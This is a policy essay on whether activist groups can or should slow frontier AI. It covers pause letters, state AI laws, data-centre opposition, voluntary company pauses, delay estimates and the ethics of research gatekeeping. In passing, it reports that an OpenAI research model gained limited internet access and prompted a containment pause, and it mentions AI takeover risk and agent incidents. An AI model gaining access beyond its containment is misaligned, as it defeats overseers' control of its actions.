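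No laboratory agreed to pause, and no government forced one to. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he founded a rival AI company. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he criticised the letter and did not present the schedule as a response to it.

The letter probably helped put extreme risks on the agenda. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in November Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. ChatGPT had made AI a major news story before the letter, so some of that attention would have come anyway.

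The institute's second letter, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. These conditions made the proposed prohibition a moratorium.

The signatories were an unusually mixed group. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Rifkin's 1983 alliance against germline engineering was similarly broad. It is easier to get a broad alliance to sign a statement than to lobby together for years.

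Companies did not change course. Thirteen months later, Meta's chief was warning that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). A congresswoman responded by asking how many more of the industry's own engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. She thought these insiders, rather than the campaigners, should have persuaded her colleagues.

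ControlAI has had more success with politicians. By December 2025 it had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful systems. Stop AI's blockades led to arrests but no change in research. One of its founders spent about a month on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in September 2025, but the company did not stop its work.

### The fight over state laws

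Campaigners have done best when defending existing laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, supporters of the ban tied it to federal broadband money to give states a financial reason to comply.

Child-safety groups fought the provision, as did Bannon and other conservative populists who saw it as a gift to large technology companies. So did 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the provision's main sponsor. She then abandoned the deal, saying it would let companies continue to exploit children, artists and conservatives. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99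 votes to 1.

The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once he knew he had lost, and a day or two earlier he and Blackburn had been working on a version that might have passed. Campaigners still deserve some credit, because they gave conservative senators a reason to oppose something the technology industry and the White House wanted. But the governors and attorneys general were also defending their own powers, and might have objected without any campaign.

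Late in 2025 Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar provision to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to look for ways to withhold federal money from states whose laws they considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he also asked Congress for legislation. He wanted that legislation to leave state child-safety laws in place, which suggests that child-safety campaigners had made their demands politically hard to oppose.

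The dispute returned in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under discussion. The Next Web reported that month that Anthropic had called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The advocates can claim a small success, since the company gave way within days of their criticism, but it promised only a new draft.

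States have passed much milder measures than a pause. In 2024 California's legislature approved a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after intense opposition from the industry. A year later he signed SB 53, which instead requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Advocacy groups, including the youth organisation Encode, sponsored both bills and influenced the content of the law, but they had to give up the provisions that could have held back a model.

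Much the same happened in New York. In June 2025 legislators passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before the act became law. From January 2027 large developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois went slightly further in July 2026 by requiring annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor may find that a company has broken its own rules, but none of these laws requires a company to get permission before training a model.

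### Industry money

Technology investors and companies responded to the state laws by spending on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds to support candidates who favour lighter regulation.

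Olson's theory would predict this, since a handful of firms each have billions of dollars at stake. The spending can also influence politicians it never targets. A legislator who watches a colleague face millions of dollars of hostile advertising may decide to work on another subject, though nobody can count the bills that were never introduced for this reason.

Some money now goes to the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This makes the contest less one-sided, but advocates of regulation now rely partly on a company they want to regulate. Although Anthropic supports safety rules, it sells some of the most advanced models, so it is unlikely to pay for a campaign to ban such models.

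### Writers, parents and chatbots

Unions and parents have had some of the clearest successes, all of them over how companies use AI rather than what they develop. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike bars studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from forcing writers to use it. The union could enforce its demand because the studios needed its members' work.

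In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots imitate fictional people. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with one of them. Other families also sued, and politicians began to question the company. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, citing questions from regulators and recent news reports among its reasons.

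These campaigners had the features that Pi and colleagues found in disputes that ended quickly, including an obvious harm and a company that was plainly responsible. Character.AI could also stay in business without its youngest users, whereas a leading AI company would lose much more by not training its next model.

### Stopping data centres

Local opponents of data centres have stopped more projects than all other AI campaigners combined. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, estimated that opposition blocked or delayed American projects worth $64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. About a quarter of this was blocked and the rest delayed. The estimate counts a delayed project's full value, even if the delay lasts only a few months.

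Heatmap News instead counted cancellations that followed local opposition, and found at least 25 in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. These projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, nearly half of what OpenAI and its partners planned for their Stargate programme alone. Even this count may overstate the opponents' influence, because developers often consider several sites for one data centre and drop some for lack of power or customers.

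Local opposition almost certainly stopped some data centres. Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis in September 2025, minutes before a council vote it was expected to lose. That December the city council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data centre that the former senator Kyrsten Sinema had personally lobbied for. Both councils had the power to refuse, and residents would remember how their members voted.

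But a refusal often moves the project somewhere else. Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 and said it would look for another one in the area. In August 2025, Tucson's council refused to annex the land for a large data centre and supply it with water. The developer redesigned the data centre to use much less water and carried on with it outside the city limits.

That may be acceptable to the residents. Most of them object to higher electricity bills, noise or the use of scarce water, and few say they are trying to slow AI research. If the same computers run 50 miles away instead, the town has still succeeded in keeping out the data centre, but PauseAI would have gained very little.

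Developers would find it harder to avoid a wider moratorium by moving. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national halt to new data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders supported one. Congress has not passed one. In April 2026 the legislature of Maine, where the industry barely existed, approved the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project planned at a former paper mill.

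### When the companies slowed down

In 2026 two leading AI companies briefly paused some of their work, something campaigners had been asking for since 2023. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI used the time to improve containment, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has since resumed this work with tighter controls.

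Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. Smaller-scale research would continue. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

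These halts were much narrower than the one PauseAI wants. Each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and neither made restarting depend on an outside inspector's approval or on what its competitors did.

There is also no direct evidence that campaigners caused them. OpenAI gave an accident as the reason for its September pause, which ended almost three weeks before the October walkout. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after PauseAI's march in London, but a company is unlikely to reschedule its most expensive project that quickly because a thousand people marched. The 2014 pause in gain-of-function research also followed accidents, but in that case an outside group had proposed the measure three months before the government adopted it. No similar document links the companies' decisions to a campaign.

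The companies' explanations are not conclusive either, because executives have good reason to present a delay as responsible management rather than admit giving in to protesters. Campaigners may also have influenced the decisions indirectly, since they helped make a public reputation for safety valuable. Politicians who were considering stricter laws gave companies a reason to show restraint first. Many AI researchers have shared the campaigners' fears for years, so some of the pressure probably came from the companies' own staff. The closest precedent may be the gene-splicing pause of 1974, when the researchers themselves chose to stop and later decided when it was safe to continue.

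### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

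American law generally lets competitors lobby together for regulation, so speeches in favour of a law should not be enough for the subscribers to win. They would have to show that the companies agreed among themselves to hold back. If they can, good intentions may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider its argument that cheaper bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

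This is a problem for campaigners because the 2023 letter asked for a pause that included all the main developers, and competition law makes a voluntary agreement of that kind risky. A company can pause alone without that legal risk, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but its rivals may then overtake it. A legal requirement to pause would remove the legal risk, since companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement among themselves. The lawsuit therefore gives campaigners another reason to concentrate on legislators.

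The case could also help settle whether the protesters influenced the 2026 slowdowns. If it goes far enough, the companies will have to hand over internal messages about why they supported slowing down, and historians may learn whether anyone in those discussions mentioned the protesters.

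## Whether such groups could hold back transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, including systems better than people at most intellectual work. The companies closest to building it pay for the research themselves, so campaigners can't restrict it by attaching a condition to a federal budget, as opponents of embryo research did. Most of their other options affect the products and buildings around the research rather than the research itself.

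### Which levers reach the leading companies

Cancelling every government grant for AI research would hurt universities but barely slow these companies. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. By comparison, the NIH spent about $88 million on human embryonic stem cell research in all of fiscal 2008.

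Legislation reaches further because it binds a company no matter who funds its work. On 8 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit research itself. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cap the share of computing a developer may use for frontier research and bar the developer from using a new model to speed up that research until a waiting period had passed. The rules would start in April 2027 and apply only to developers that had spent over $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained at least one very large model. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, is a co-sponsor. But campaigners had to give up the strongest parts of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and SB 27 would require more than either.

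A judge can stop a training run only if it breaks a law, and few laws cover training. Rifkin was able to delay the frost experiment because a federal agency had approved it without an environmental review. No agency approves training runs, so opponents have no approval to challenge. Copyright is a partial exception. Authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about what it now spends on computing in two weeks.

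Market pressure works best on a company that can easily replace the product people object to. An AI company that stopped improving its models would lose customers to its rivals, so a boycott would have to be enormous to outweigh that loss. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* points instead to the suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and Nvidia designs the leading ones for AI. Advanced AI depends on these three companies, but they earn far more from AI orders than a boycott could cost them. Governments can order them to refuse customers, as the United States already does with exports of advanced chips to China.

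Campaigns can use site permission against data centres, but the effect on research depends on how much computing the research needs. The remaining lever is stigma, which some people think could be the most powerful.

### Stigma and a small number of people to persuade

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that a moral backlash could delay human-level AI more than formal regulation would. He expected people to become angry about lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence, and to start seeing AI research as evil. Researchers would then leave for other well-paid computing jobs, investors would sell, and suppliers would refuse to deal with the companies. Laws would be easier to pass, and ordinary people would help enforce them by reporting violators. Miller thought AI researchers were especially vulnerable because they were used to prestige and had little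 experience of being hated.

Only a minority of the scientists Kempner surveyed said they had dropped studies after the public attack on their grants. AI researchers have more money and powerful employers to protect them. Few Americans trust AI companies' leaders, yet Anthropic's computing bill has grown from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion a year. Miller could reply that this distrust is not yet stigma, since AI researchers have no trouble finding friends or landlords. But then his prediction depends on a much stronger reaction than anyone has seen so far.

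The anger might also have the wrong target. Most of Miller's triggers involve products that already exist, and a company can withdraw a sexual chatbot and carry on training its next model. Stigma might also make the field less careful if it drove out the most conscientious researchers first.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in 2022 for at least trying to slow AI down. She wrote that people often leave valuable technologies undeveloped, and that economic pressure is weaker than it looks. She also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would achieve a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence for this.

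Since then, the argument has persuaded many people inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI could soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing AI, but they did not promise to stop work themselves. Persuading insiders therefore seems easier than Grace's critics expected, but it may not be enough to hold back AI.

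Grace also questioned whether developers are really in an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each own ten units of wealth, and building a weapon costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, so each does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposed that building AI has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything both players own. The average results for one player are:

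| | The other does not build | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Does not build | 0 | −10 |
| Builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. With these numbers, building first is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent. If the disaster caused a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the chance would have to be below about 8 per cent.

The numbers are invented, but they show that whether there is a race depends partly on how dangerous leaders believe AI to be. Campaigners can change that belief, but leaders on both sides have to change their minds, and each has to know that the other has.

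### Rivals, armies and published models

The usual objection to a pause is that China would overtake the United States. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, more computing power means more automated researchers and workers, so the United States could slow down and still stay ahead. Parrack acknowledges that this could fail if, for example, China pooled its computing power while American companies could not, or if export controls broke down.

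A slower American frontier might also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models whose answers they could use to train their own (distillation). If so, leakage to China would be lower than critics usually assume.

These replies support a slowdown of months better than one of many years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. PauseAI is too optimistic when it says a ban in the United States, or even just California, would be enough because the rest of the world is "pretty far behind".

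Armies are another source of demand, and they don't need to please consumers. When Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon found other suppliers. The Soviet and American governments gave up some nuclear tests and missiles despite their rivalry, but they could detect each other's large test explosions from far away and send inspectors to count missiles. A training run is much harder to detect. The treaty on biological weapons was also hard to verify, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

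Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or modify them. Nobody can recall a published model, just as the religious leaders of 1980 feared nobody could recall a new life form. Halting work on the most advanced models would still help if no published model yet has the most dangerous abilities, especially if the developers who publish weights depend on copying the leading developers.

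That protection would weaken with time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of running a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. More people could then afford uses of existing models that only the largest companies can afford now.

Demanding a pause can also lose campaigners political support. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, most people who preferred a temporary ban to no regulation apparently preferred safety standards to a ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", even though he wants slower progress. PauseAI answers that its demand makes moderate proposals look more reasonable. The experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg give little support to this claim, since radical demands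 alone did not have that effect.

### What refusing data centres would do

Local opponents of data centres may unintentionally slow frontier AI less than they would if it needed ever larger data centres. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations.

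About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older model, could do that many operations in three months at 40 per cent of their top speed. They would use roughly 45 megawatts. The data centres that American developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, enough for about 100 such training runs at once. Anthropic could have trained any of these models in one medium-sized data centre, so to prevent the training, opponents would have had to keep such a data centre out of nearly every town.

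Some models use more. Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though Kaplan says outside estimates for Claude have usually been too high.

But companies also need computers to discover better algorithms, and Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes why: researchers have to run experiments to learn which of their ideas work. In the equation Tadepalli uses, the rate of progress in software is proportional to

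(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Halving computing power while keeping labour the same would therefore slow this progress by about 27 per cent. The slowdown would be greater if AI systems running on the same computers did much of the labour.

Genewein and colleagues' growth rates allow a rough calculation of what blocking data centres could achieve. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become at least three times as efficient. Together these multiply "effective" computing by about 11 a year. The table shows how long a year's growth at this rate would take if campaigners permanently blocked part of the world's new capacity, with no leakage.

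| Share of new capacity blocked | Yearly growth in effective computing | Time needed for a normal year's growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11-fold | 12 months |
| A quarter | 9-fold | 13 months |
| Half | 7-fold | 15 months |
| All | 3-fold | 26 months |

The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, so it understates the effect of a severe shortage. It probably overstates the effect of a mild one, because companies could prioritize research over serving customers. Actual campaigns are nowhere near blocking a quarter of the world's new capacity, and many of the projects they stop move elsewhere. A national moratorium would do more, but it would have to cover new chips in existing buildings, and companies could still build abroad.

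Better algorithms also make it harder for governments to enforce a pause. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 10²⁵ in two years. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026) therefore calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of computers. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the Claude models, and that the strongest may have needed more. Even so, a limit on operations would have to be lowered every year to keep the same capabilities out of reach.

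### What a delay is worth

Anthropic's decision to put off its next main training run by at least six weeks is a small test of what a pause can achieve. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland says this is probably a slight underestimate.

The delay is short because Anthropic postponed one training run and continued its research. Its staff and existing models can keep testing ideas, so the run may start in January with better methods. The company can also use reinforcement learning to improve the models it already has. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but their later capability scores were 127 and 149.

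Limits on research itself could have more effect:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days instead | About 2 months, and 3½–5 months |
| Capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of computing | About a year |

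The first three estimates are medians from Lifland, who generously assumed that the 60–90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found a similar result for superintelligence and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

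Larsen and Dean (2026) give the last estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, where they propose that independent auditors check how companies use their computers. In their illustration, a company devotes 64 per cent of its computing to capabilities research. In Tadepalli's equation, cutting that share to 15 per cent with the same labour would roughly halve the speed of research, so an estimate of a year is plausible.

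These figures are not independent, however, because Lifland, Larsen and Dean all belong to the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used its model. The project also wants a much longer slowdown, which gives it a reason to stress how little a voluntary one achieves. The model assumes that AI will increasingly automate AI research, so if that happens more slowly than expected, the delays could be quite different.

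If Anthropic stopped research as well as training, it would stop making progress while its rivals continued. If every leading developer stopped both for six weeks, that would delay dangerous capabilities by about six weeks. Companies might make up some of that time afterwards, because they would still receive new chips during the halt.

People who want a delay disagree about how long it needs to be. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Larsen and Dean think that one year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, but that governments could use it to agree on something more lasting. By their standard, a campaign that wins a short delay succeeds only if somebody has a plan for using it.

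### AI compared with embryos, pathogens and reactors

Each of the earlier campaigns had at least one advantage that campaigners against frontier AI lack.

| | Embryo research | High-risk pathogen research | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main funder | Government, then donors and states | Government | Utilities | Companies |
| Visibility | Low | Low | High | High for data centres, low for training |
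| Substitutes | Adult and induced stem cells | Safer experiments, for some questions | Coal, gas and renewables | Narrower AI, for some uses |
| Rivalry between states | Weak | Moderate | Weak for electricity | Strong |
| Warning shots | None | Laboratory accidents | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Incidents with AI agents, so far without a catastrophe |

AI could be harder to hold back than nuclear power, which may look like the closest match because wealthy companies built large facilities that residents could oppose. A company can train a model in one place, run it in another and copy it in minutes, whereas a reactor produces electricity only where it stands and takes years to replace. Utilities also stopped ordering reactors when demand for electricity slowed, but demand for AI is still growing fast.

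Pathogen research is more like AI in the kind of harm people fear, since one accident could affect the whole world. The 2014 pause also shows how campaigners might use an early AI accident to press for restrictions. Soon after the laboratory accidents, the Cambridge Working Group asked for a halt and a study, which gave the government a proposal to adopt. But the government funded most of that research, so it could pause the work by withholding money. To pause AI development after an accident, it would probably need a new law or an emergency power.

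Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks a push for a federal pause would be worthwhile only after an incident about ten times as severe as one earlier in 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tenfold figure is a guess. Governments might also respond to such an incident by funding their own AI programmes, particularly if they blamed a foreign rival.

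### Veto, delay and pressure on governments

No civil-society group has a veto over frontier AI, and none is likely to get one. To have one, a group would need the power to stop every capable developer, and there will probably be more of them as costs fall. Even an employees' strike that closed one company would leave the others free to continue.

Delay is more realistic, but a long one is unlikely. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, reports a panel's forecasts for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work. The panel gave a 19 per cent chance that deliberate slowing by companies or governments would delay it by a year or more. Campaigners could claim credit for only part of that chance. If their efforts had doubled it to 19 per cent, for example, they would have added nine or ten percentage points.

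Campaigners' best chance of a longer delay is to get governments to act. Governments can restrict chip exports, inspect data centres and negotiate with China, which churches and protest groups can't do. A government that compels companies to stop also assures each of them that its rivals will stop too, which the companies can't safely arrange among themselves under competition law.

What campaigners should do depends on how much time they have. Jurkovic expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows it down, and argues that most non-technical work on AI safety would take too long to help. On that view, campaigners should concentrate on persuading the companies and California's government within six to 12 months. Germany's anti-nuclear movement took 35 years to build a party and a public majority. The churches and unions now taking up AI could become a similar political force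 if transformative AI is 15 or 20 years away, but if it is two years away, campaigners will have to work mostly with the members, allies and draft laws they already have.

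## Whether such groups should decide what research goes ahead

Even if campaigners could hold back dangerous research, that would not mean they should. A group that stops an experiment and a scientist who goes ahead with one both make a choice for patients, farmers and neighbours who had no say in it.

### The case for outside gatekeepers

Researchers and funders usually judge the risks of their own work, and they have reasons to judge them leniently. A virologist gets credit for a striking experiment, while an accident could harm people on other continents. Even a scrupulous scientist may underestimate a danger if acknowledging it would end years of work.

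The people put at risk by dangerous research have seldom agreed to it. Doctors need informed consent from anyone they experiment on, but nobody asks the residents of a city whether they accept a small chance that a virus will escape from a laboratory. A campaign group that speaks for residents is a poor substitute for their consent, though it may be the best one available.

Regulators could protect these people, but they sometimes come to serve the industry they oversee. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Until 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. The NIH has a similar conflict when it oversees the safety of research it funds. An outside group has less to lose by finding a problem.

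### Unelected and hard to hold to account

Voters can remove a legislator who blocks a useful treatment, but only members and donors can punish a campaign group for the same mistake, and they may give more after a famous victory. They also suffer little from the mistake themselves. A donor in a rich country, for example, isn't harmed if vitamin-enriched rice never reaches poor children.

Human-rights law recognises the interests of people who would benefit from research. The International Science Council's *The Right to Participate in and Benefit from Science* (2024) stresses that everyone, not only scientists, has both rights. But this helps both sides, since a patient can claim the right to benefit and a campaigner the right to take part.

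Campaigners are unelected, but so are scientists and grant reviewers, and most campaigners succeed only by persuading someone with official power. The churches that lobbied President Bush used ordinary democratic means, and the next president reversed his policy. Being unelected would matter much more if a group held a permanent veto of its own.

### Is there a right to research?

Some scientists and patients argue that research deserves legal protection from such pressure. In 2004 Proposition 71 gave Californians a constitutional right to conduct stem-cell research. Before the vote, the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Stepping Out of Line in Stem Cell Research* objected that voters would be "undermining their own democratic safeguards" and handing control to scientists and companies. As of 2009, the US Supreme Court had never directly addressed whether the federal Constitution protects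 research, according to Weinstein's *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science*.

The political theorist Mark Brown distinguishes two ways to understand a right to research. The more common one treats it as protecting individuals from interference by government and society. Brown prefers to treat it as part of belonging to a democratic community, whose members need to be free to ask questions. In *Cosa significa avere un diritto alla ricerca?*, he argues that this view supports a general right to inquire but doesn't protect every scientific project. The right also doesn't show that a project is worth doing, so scientists still have to persuade other citizens to support it.

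Brown's distinction is useful because an experiment is an action as well as a way of asking a question. Making a virus spread more easily might endanger people in a way that reading about it does not. Even a strong right to do research would not oblige taxpayers to fund it, so such a right would be a better argument against a legal ban than against a funding limit.

### What informed citizens would choose

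The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a standard for judging research agendas in his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. Dale Jamieson explains the procedure in his review "Science's Social Responsibility", published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Citizens with different preferences learn about the possible research, listen to each other and revise their views. Impartial experts then estimate the chances of success, an arbitrator draws up possible agendas, and the citizens vote on which best reflects the community's wishes.

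Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" if its agenda matches what this meeting would have chosen, even if the meeting never takes place. He wanted to avoid both rule by experts and "vulgar democracy", in which research follows whatever preferences people happen to have. He complained, for instance, that medical research neglected diseases of the poor. Critics had estimated that only 10 per cent of its funding went to diseases that caused 90 per cent of the world's ill health.

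Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, objects that people are not very good at predicting what an imaginary meeting would decide. He also argues that people who value democracy need not settle every question democratically, since individuals have rights that a majority should not override. Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, likewise argues that Kitcher's ideal fails to guide action. Jamieson suspected that Kitcher had assumed his ideal citizens would share his own views.

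Campaign groups fall far short of Kitcher's ideal. People join them because they already agree with the cause, and a campaigner who changed sides after listening to patients would probably have to resign. But a panel of scientists awarding grants also falls short, and a campaign can alert the panel to information or interests it has overlooked.

Kitcher did not think free inquiry was an absolute right. He argued that scientists should sometimes refrain from research likely to harm disadvantaged people, such as some studies of racial differences in ability. But he opposed banning such research by law, partly because a ban could make supporters of the research look like martyrs for truth.

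### Religious reasons for laws

Many opponents of embryo research are religious, which raises the question of whether a law should rest on beliefs that other citizens do not share. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that on the most basic political questions, people should give reasons that citizens of other faiths, or none, could reasonably accept. He later allowed them to argue from religion if they also offered suitable non-religious reasons in due course.

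Robert Audi proposed that citizens should not support any law that restricts what people may do unless they have an adequate secular reason for it and are willing to offer that reason. He added that the reason should be enough to motivate them by itself.

Nicholas Wolterstorff, who debated Audi in their book *Religion in the Public Square* (1997), thought Audi's rule was unfair. Many believers feel obliged to follow their faith in everything they do, including voting. Under the rule, they would have to set aside their deepest convictions, while a utilitarian could still vote on utilitarian grounds. Wolterstorff asked only that citizens argue civilly, respect the constitution and aim at justice rather than their own advantage.

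The dispute matters less for embryo research than one might expect, because opponents can argue without mentioning God that the research kills a human being. The opposing view that an early embryo has a weaker claim to protection is also a moral judgement, and Audi's rule can't be used to choose between them.

The rule is also easier to satisfy with a funding limit, which leaves the research legal. In 2009 ten members of the president's bioethics council defended Bush's policy as a way "to reconcile the need for research with the moral concerns people have", according to Christianity Today's *Members of President’s Bioethics Council Voice Objections* (2009). A government can give that reason without endorsing any religion. But the same reason would apply equally to a pacifist who objects to paying for weapons research.

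### Fourteen days or thirty

British law tries to accommodate people who disagree about embryos by letting researchers use each embryo for a limited time. Researchers must stop at 14 days, or sooner if the primitive streak appears, which is the first sign of the line along which the body will form. A government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament adopted it in 1990. Many other countries have copied it.

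Warnock admitted that the 14-day limit was partly arbitrary, but wanted a clear number because "everyone can count up to 14", as BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* recounts. Seven of the 16 members of her committee opposed creating embryos for research, and three of those seven also opposed using leftover embryos.

The limit did not restrict scientists at first, because until about ten years ago nobody could keep an embryo alive for that long. Center for Genetics and Society's *Limit on lab-grown human embryos dropped by stem-cell body* reports that in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research replaced the fixed limit in its guidelines with case-by-case review. One member of the society, who writes the blog The Niche, thought it unnecessarily risky to leave the matter open-ended.

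On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, proposed a new limit of 30 days for growing human embryos in the lab, in *Policy options for the future of the 14-day rule* (2026). Researchers who wanted to go past 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the fertility regulator would enforce it. The Council argued that the research could lead to fewer miscarriages and more successful fertility treatment. Thirty days would also let scientists watch the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The regulator had already asked for a longer limit, but only Parliament can change the law.

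Critics of the proposal hold very different views of the embryo. The Christian Institute, a British evangelical campaign group, called the push for a longer limit a "moral outrage". The Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Closing the Slippery Slope from a 14-Day Rule to an N-Day Rule*, written before this proposal, argues that the only moral limit is zero days and that permitting some research led to demands for more. For someone who thinks an embryo is a person, a 14-day limit and a 30-day limit hardly differ, because the embryo dies either way.

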